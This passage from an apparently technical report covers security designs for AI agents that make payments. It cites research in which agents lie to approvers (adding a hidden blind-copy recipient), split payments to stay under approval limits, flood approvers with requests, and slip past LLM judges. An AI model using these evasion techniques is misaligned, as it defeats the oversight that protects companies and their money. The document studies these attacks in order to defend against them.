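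He and Yu also simulated validators whose errors were more closely correlated. Unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% at 1. Measurements by other researchers suggest that high correlations are realistic.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

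Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong in about 1.8% of cases. The majority vote was wrong in 6.7% of cases, only slightly fewer than the average single model.

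Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The correlation between leading models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), it was only 0.07. But small models make more mistakes, and in the same 400 cases, a mixed panel of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better.

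Researchers often convert these correlations into an "effective" number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of the correlation may come from the questions, because two thirds of the sample were items with medium or high disagreement among people.

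The effective number measures how much information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict whether a panel will outperform its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products, had an effective number of only 2.6, yet the panel did better than every judge in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Weak models that share a misconception can outvote a strong one.

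All of these studies measured errors that models made when nobody was trying to deceive them. An attacker can look for wording that fools several models at once, so their errors could be more correlated during an attack. He and Yu argue that an injection written for one model is less likely to work on others, but the unsafe scenarios they describe are dangerous changes to servers, not text written to deceive the validators.

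A payments company would probably get more independence from one validator that applies written rules and another that uses a language model than from two language models. If the rules set a $10,000 limit, a program that applies them will reject a $10,400 payment whatever text the invoice contains. The executor should require both validators to approve, because a fraudulent invoice within the limit would pass the written rules.

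### Ronin: one company with four keys

Signing keys can also be less independent than they look. Ronin is a blockchain network built for the game *Axie Infinity*, and its bridge let players move money to and from Ethereum. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the network had nine validators, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. In March 2022, an attacker used stolen keys to forge two withdrawals, taking 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* quotes Ronin's statement that four of the five keys belonged to Sky Mavis, the company behind the game. The fifth belonged to a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation.

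The attacker had therefore compromised only two organisations in a scheme that seemed to require five separate thefts. Suppose that each organisation had a 5% chance of compromise, and that the other five keys belonged to five different organisations. An attacker who compromised Sky Mavis would need just one more key, which gives

0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.0113

That is 1.1%, more than 300 times the 0.003% for nine truly independent validators.

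Even this may be too optimistic, because the fifth key wasn't well separated from the others. Forta's *DeFi targeted by State Sponsored Adversaries* reports that the attacker obtained it through a connection to the Axie DAO validator that had been open since November 2021 to help the network handle its load. A list of key owners would not have shown this connection. The company needs to check who can log in to each validator and which programs can send it signing requests.

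Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin's *Back to Building* says that the team had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and that withdrawals of that size will need human involvement in future. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) also reports a plan for 100 validators, which would help only if different organisations ran them.

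### Bybit: genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

Signers can approve a theft even when their keys are safe. In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign transfers from its reserve wallet. The attackers had tampered with the website of Safe{Wallet}, the software the signers used to review transactions. The website showed the signers a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

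The signers relied on the same website, which made it a common cause of failure, like a shared password. If Bybit had required twice as many signatures, the extra signers would have seen the same false transfer. Threshold cryptography wouldn't have helped either, because the signatures were valid and came from the right people.

A payments company could have the same problem if its officers all approve invoices through the same web page. An attacker who controls the page can show each officer a $2,400 payment to a known supplier while the officers' devices sign a $900,000 payment to a stranger.

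### Showing approvers what they approve

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much the source of the description of an action matters to the validator. They asked 15 language models from nine companies to decide whether to approve an agent's actions. The models saw either the agent's own description or a card generated from the actual command by a separate program. The tests included 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

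In one attack, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an address of its own. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Even a rule requiring all 15 approvals would have let the email through, because every model had read the same false description.

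| | Agent's description | Card generated from the command |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

The 16% probably overstates the problem. The test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real report, and most of the wrong refusals cited that text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

A clear card helps only if the approver relies on it. Kodathala and colleagues also replayed attacks from AgentDojo with simulated approvers, and had the agent lie about what it was doing. The card reduced successful attacks from 54% to 3% when the approver compared the displayed action with the task, but the rate stayed at 54% when the approver believed the agent's explanation, which also appeared on the card. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. No people took part in any of these tests, so it is unclear how often a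 busy finance director would notice a changed account number.

The system behind the card sends it to the user's phone, which signs a hash of the exact command. Showing the card on the phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own machine. However, Kodathala and colleagues never let the attacker control that machine's display, and the attack on Bybit's signers relied on a false display. Their formal proof also assumes that the page on the phone is honest. A dishonest page can show one action and have the phone sign another, because the phone's signing hardware doesn't display what it signs.

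A card from a single trusted program therefore protects approvers against a lying agent but leaves that program as a common cause. For a large payment that needs two officers, the company could remove it this way:

1. Each officer's device receives the complete proposal and computes the hash itself, as each validator does. The two officers use programs from different suppliers.
2. Each program displays the payment from the proposal's fields and looks up the account's owner in its own list of suppliers. It refuses to sign if there is any field it can't interpret.
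3. The officers compare the payment with the invoice, which they open in the accounting system and not through a link from the agent.
4. Each device signs the hash it computed. The executor pays only if both signatures match the hash of the payment it is about to make.

An attacker would then have to deceive two different programs in the same way. The second step matters most for unusual actions, such as the complicated instruction that Bybit's signers had to judge. A program that recognised only ordinary transfers would have rejected it. The officers also need to check the supplier list separately, or an attacker could add a false account to it in advance.

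The last step is also needed. In eight agent frameworks, Kodathala and colleagues were able to test whether someone could change an action after its approval, and in four of them this was possible.

Human approvers can also share a weakness, because a compromised agent can keep sending requests until people stop reading them. Even with limits on the number of requests, this attack worked in 45 to 60% of trials with a simulated approver. If both officers receive the same flood of requests, they are likely to become careless at the same time. The company could stop accepting proposals from an agent after a few refusals and have someone investigate.

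### Payments cut into small pieces

Kodathala and colleagues also describe an attack that they call "threshold splitting", in which the attacker divides one large payment into several that each stay below the amount above which a payment needs approval. The term is unrelated to t-of-n thresholds or to splitting a key into shares.

If the company requires two officers to approve invoices above $5,000, the agent could submit a $9,000 invoice as two payments of $4,500. Neither payment would reach the officers, however independent they are. In the tests, this attack always worked when the system checked each payment separately and never worked when it also limited the total over a period. The payments company should apply the $5,000 rule to the total it has paid each supplier over, say, the past week. It also needs the daily limit for all suppliers together, because the agent could spread the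 money over several accounts.

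## Which arrangement suits which attacker, and does combining them help?

Running several validators, each in its own TEE, protects the company better than a TEE or a threshold alone if the validators have different operators, sites and hardware makers. Small payments rarely justify that much work. For them, a validator on a separate machine is enough to keep a compromised agent away from the validator's code and key, and the executor's own limit caps the loss if somebody else breaks into that machine.

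The table compares four arrangements, assuming that t is at least two, that different organisations run the validators in the last two columns, and that nobody has compromised the executor. "Unaffected" means that the arrangement does not hinder the attack.

| Attacker | Separate machine | One TEE | t-of-n on ordinary hosts | t-of-n, each in its own TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that takes over its own machine | Stopped: the validator runs elsewhere | Costlier: if they share the machine, the agent must break the TEE | Stopped: the validators run elsewhere | Stopped: the validators run elsewhere |
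| Agent that supplies false facts | Unaffected: the validator believes them | Unaffected: the TEE protects code, not inputs | Costlier: the agent must deceive t validators with separate sources | Costlier: the agent must deceive t validators with separate sources |
| Administrator of one validator's host | Unaffected: they control the validator | Costlier: they need a TEE flaw or a rollback | Stopped: they gain one approval | Stopped: they gain one approval at most |
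| Administrators of t hosts acting together | Unaffected: one is enough | Costlier: one TEE flaw is enough | Unaffected: they have t approvals | Costlier: they must break t TEEs |
| Cloud provider of one validator | Unaffected: it controls the hypervisor | Costlier, unless the provider also makes the TEE | Stopped: it gains one approval | Stopped: it gains one approval at most |
| Person with physical access to one site | Unaffected: they can copy the memory | Costlier: they need an interposer and control of the kernel | Stopped: they gain one approval | Stopped: they gain one approval at most |
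| Holder of a stolen attestation key | Stopped: the executor doesn't use attestation | Unaffected, unless the executor lists the company's chips | Stopped: the executor doesn't use attestation | Costlier: they need keys from several makers |
| Supplier of the validator's software | Unaffected: the flaw comes with the program | Unaffected: the TEE attests the flawed program | Stopped only if the validators run different programs | Stopped only if the validators run different programs |
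| Saboteur who wants to stop payments | Unaffected: there is one machine to stop | Unaffected: the host can stop the TEE | Costlier: they must stop n − t + 1 validators | Costlier: they must stop n − t + 1 validators |

Adding TEEs to a threshold scheme matters most when one attacker reaches several hosts or several administrators act together. But an executor that trusts attestations can accept a forged one, a risk that ordinary hosts don't have.

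### A separately administered machine

The simplest option is to run the validator on a machine where the agent has no account. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a validator of this kind that also checks who is asking. Users sign each message they send to the agent, and the validator allows an action only if the sender of the latest verified message has permission for it. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can pretend they come from the finance director but can't forge the director's signature.

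Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios on each of 15 language models. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The validator blocked every harmful action the models attempted, but as Kodathala acknowledges, a policy that forbids a tool will obviously block it. In a more informative comparison on nine other cases, the full validator blocked all nine, while a version that checked the action but not the user blocked four. In the other five, an impostor tried to use a tool that the real user was allowed to use.

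Kodathala also used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test a rule that allows payments only to known payees. The rule blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A payments company using this rule needs a quick way for staff to add payees.

None of these tests measured how much it helps to run the validator on a separate machine. Kodathala leaves a comparison with defences inside the agent's own process to future work, and says that a compromised validator host defeats the design. The case for separation is still strong, because an agent can't edit files on a machine it can't reach. But the agent must have no way to reach its tools except through the validator. When two agent frameworks kept their built-in tools, the model used those and never consulted the validator.

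The validator took at most 0.03 ms to decide, excluding the network trip to the other machine. It holds a copy of each user's signing key, which is unsuitable for large payments because an intruder in the validator could forge messages from the finance director. Public-key signatures avoid this because the validator needs only the public half of each key.

### A signing key in dedicated hardware

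The company can also keep the approval key in a TPM, a smart card or a hardware security module (HSM), a device built to store keys and sign with them. The key never enters the computer's memory, so an intruder can't copy it. But they can still send the device a payment to sign, and the device can't detect whether the validator has checked it.

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, measured this problem with agents that sign documents. They hid instructions in the agents' reading material and first gave the agents a protected key without any further checks. In 18 of 108 trials, the agent got a signature on a document the attacker had chosen. The protection did prevent key theft. When the key was an ordinary file, 8 of 36 attempts to read it succeeded, but with the hardware design there was no file to read.

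The proposed remedy is for the operator to register a hash of the right document before the agent reads anything from outside. A program in front of the device then refuses to sign any other document. With this check, none of the 108 attacks on signing succeeded. A payments company could do the same by registering the amount and account from a purchase order before the agent opens the invoice.

When nobody can name the document in advance, a person has to approve the signature. Sambrook and Sovio also tried a language model as a judge, and it worked until the attacker chose a plausible file name. When the user asked for "contract.txt" and the agent submitted "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked none of the 60 trials.

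The attacks were run on a software emulator of the hardware. A request took about 10 ms on the emulator and about 350 ms on a real TPM. With the language model as judge, a request on the real TPM took about 1.4 seconds. At 350 ms each, 10,000 file changes would take nearly an hour.

The program that compares the hashes runs on the host, and Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating system kernel from their threat model. An intruder who controls the payments validator's host could therefore skip the checks and have the device sign any approval. Unlike a thief who has copied the key, the intruder would lose this power when the company removed them from the machine. Before then, however, they could have the device sign postdated approvals to use later. The executor can block these by choosing a fresh nonce for each payment and accepting only an approval that contains it.

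A TEE closes the gap by holding the policy check and the signing key together. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes Turnkey, a commercial signing service built this way, whose isolated signer signs a request only if it satisfies the policy.

### Actions that carry a proof

A third option is to require the agent, or a program working for it, to prove that an action meets the policy. The executor checks the proof and doesn't have to trust whoever made it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to turn a written policy into arithmetic for such proofs. Each statement becomes a number that is 0 if the statement is true and positive if it is false. "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

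Suppose the agent has already spent $7,000 today, and the policy says that the new total must not exceed $10,000 and that the money must go to account 111 or 222. Let c be 0 if the new total is within the limit and 1 if it isn't. The whole policy becomes

R = c + (account − 111)² · (account − 222)²

A $2,400 payment to account 222 gives R = 0, so the agent can prove that the payment complies. A $3,100 payment to the same account gives R = 1, and a $2,400 payment to account 223 gives R = 112² × 1² = 12,544. No valid proof exists for either of these two payments, apart from a negligible chance of error in the cryptography.

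An attacker who compromised the validator couldn't get a forbidden payment past this check. But this rule is so short that the executor could calculate R itself. A proof is more useful when the calculation is long or some of the data must stay secret.

The idea is still at an early stage. Gabbay presents the mathematics and leaves performance tests to future work. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Fernández-Fernández (2026) built a small working example that ties a proof to the agent, the request, its context and the policy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is stricter because it requires the agent to prove that a call will respect a constraint in every outcome that a model of the tool allows.

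These proofs can't express a judgment such as "this invoice looks genuine" unless somebody can reduce it to a formal rule. They also don't check that their input data is correct. If the $7,000 in the example should have been $9,000, the agent could still produce a valid proof for the $2,400 payment. As Gabbay says, a proof doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the program that translated it was free of bugs.

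### What a TEE adds to a threshold

If a validator runs in a TEE, the administrator of its host needs a hardware flaw or a rollback to misuse the validator. If a threshold of validators must also approve each action, an attacker who breaks one TEE gets only one approval. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) similarly argues that privacy holds as long as either the hardware or its operator remains trustworthy.

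The benefit depends on how well the company separates the validators. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of taking over a given operator's hosts, and there is a 20% chance that a particular make of TEE has a flaw they can use. Both figures are illustrations. A single validator in a TEE then has a 5% × 20% = 1% risk. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the chance that the attacker can approve payments is:

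| Hardware | One operator runs all three | Three separate operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosts | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same make of TEE | 1% | 0.15% |
| Three different makes | 0.52% | 0.03% |

With one make of TEE and three operators, the attack succeeds only if that make has a flaw and at least two operators are compromised, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.00725, or about 0.15%. With three makes and one operator, the operator must be compromised and at least two makes must have flaws, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.104, or 0.52%. On these figures, separate operators help more than separate makes. A company that buys three kinds of processor but gives one administrator the passwords to all of them would be better protected with one kind of processor and three separate administrators.

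Using chips from different makers doesn't help much against a physical attack, since TEE.fail used the same technique on Intel and AMD machines. A technician with access to all three validators in one building could attack them one after another, so the company should also spread them over separate sites.

The table also leaves out the risk from software that all three validators run. A 0.5% chance of an exploitable flaw in that software would raise the lowest risk in the table from 0.03% to about 0.53%.

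*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for managing a group of different TEEs over a long period. Each member holds shares of the group's secrets. When a TEE maker announces a flaw, the members vote to remove the affected machines and then refresh the shares. No single administrator can add or remove a member. The system added less than 18% overhead to calculations on shared secrets, compared with running the same cryptography without the system.

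Xu and colleagues assume that flaws in different TEEs are unrelated, but their prototype doesn't fully meet this condition. It uses Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology, and the attestations of both Intel products depend on the same key in each machine. A payments company should therefore treat SGX and TDX as one when counting independent TEEs. The system also can't respond to a flaw in a TEE until somebody discloses it or a compromised member visibly misbehaves.

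Mixed hardware takes more work to run. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) notes that each TEE needs its own software implementation and has its own methods of attestation and key management. If three validators each run on a different maker's hardware, the company has to follow three makers' security bulletins and maintain three sets of measurements.

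### Signal's three kinds of enclave

The messaging service Signal has built such a system so that users who lose their phones can recover their secret key with a short PIN. The servers must limit guesses so that no one can find the PIN by trying every possibility. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal divides the secret among Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP machines at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. An attacker has to break all three to get around the limit. By July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

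Storing or recovering a key took 365 ms on average, mostly spent waiting for distant servers. The servers cost only $0.0025 per user per year because Signal has so many users. A company that needs three machines for its own payments won't get a similar saving.

Signal runs all three groups of servers itself because, as Connell and colleagues explain, reliable outside organisations are hard to find and expensive. It therefore depends on the TEEs to restrain its own staff, and on users' apps to check which code the servers run. This is closest to the "three different makes, one operator" case in the table, except that an attacker needs all three groups instead of two.

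Signal's system is good evidence that a company can operate three kinds of TEE together, but its servers have a much easier job than a payments validator:

- They enforce one fixed rule, a limit on guesses, and never learn whether a guess was right. A payments validator has to interpret invoices and obtain facts from outside.
- Signal chose a protocol in which the three groups don't need to communicate with each other. Payments validators have to agree on a running total, or leave it to the executor.
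- The user's own app combines the answers, and the user has no reason to cheat themselves. An agent that proposes payments may be working for an attacker.
- If one group of servers fails, most users can make a new backup because their phones still hold the secret. A company can't recreate a payment that has gone to a thief.

Shade agents, on the NEAR blockchain, are a closer precedent. According to *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), several independent TEEs must all sign a transaction, so if one is compromised, the others can block the transaction. But if every TEE runs the same agent on the same invoice, one planted instruction could cause them all to sign.

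### Three levels of protection for the payments company

The company can protect some actions more than others. It could use one validator for routine payments, three for large transfers, and a slower procedure for policy changes.

| | Small routine payments | Large transfers | Changes to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | One validator with written rules, on a separate machine, with its key in hardware | Two officers, and 2-of-3 validators in different TEEs | Two officers from different teams, 2-of-3 validators and a day's notice |
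| Delay | Under half a second | About a second for the machines, hours for the officers | At least a day |
| Cost | About $8 a month for the machine | About $420 a month for the machines, plus upkeep of three platforms | A few hours of staff time per change |
| Main remaining risk | The validator's administrator can take up to $10,000 a day | A flaw shared by two validators, after someone has deceived the officers | Officers who collude or approve carelessly |

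The machine costs use the prices that Jin and colleagues compared for Proof-of-Guardrail. Prices at other providers will differ.

**Small routine payments** are those of up to $5,000 to known suppliers, within the $10,000 daily limit. If nobody notices a theft for five working days, the company loses at most $50,000, because the executor enforces the daily limit itself. With the illustrative risks above, a TEE would reduce the annual chance of such a theft from 5% to 1%, saving about $2,000 a year on average. It would cost about $1,600 more than the ordinary machine, not counting staff time. For most companies that isn't worth the trouble, but it would be if an outside firm administered the validator and the company had reason to distrust that firm.

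Large transfers need stronger protection. If a theft would cost $900,000, replacing one ordinary validator with three under separate operators reduces the average annual loss by about $38,000. Putting all three in different TEEs reduces the loss by roughly another $6,300 but adds about $4,800 in machine costs. The company should separate the operators first. The case for TEEs is marginal at $900,000, but they are clearly worthwhile when a single theft could cost several million.

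These estimates leave out the officers' approval because an attacker may deceive the officers, as happened at Bybit. The validators should check the transfer against the purchase order that the officers registered before the agent read the invoice. One validator should run a different program from the other two, and the executor should require its approval for every large transfer, so that an attacker can't get one approved just by exploiting a bug in the program the other two share. Large transfers will stop whenever that validator is down, which is acceptable for payments that can wait a few hours. The executor should also check the officers' signatures itself and accept attestations only from listed chips, or from AWS for a Nitro enclave.

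**Changes to the policy** include raising a limit, accepting a new measurement, and adding a validator or a chip. They should go through the strictest procedure, because one bad change can permit any number of bad payments. The agent should have no way to propose them. Sambrook and Sovio likewise leave the commands that register approved documents out of the agent's list of tools.

The validators confirm that both officers have signed and that the one-day notice period has passed, and the executor checks the same things before accepting the change. TEEs help little here, since the main danger is that the officers approve something they shouldn't. A change that tightens a limit is safe enough to take effect immediately.
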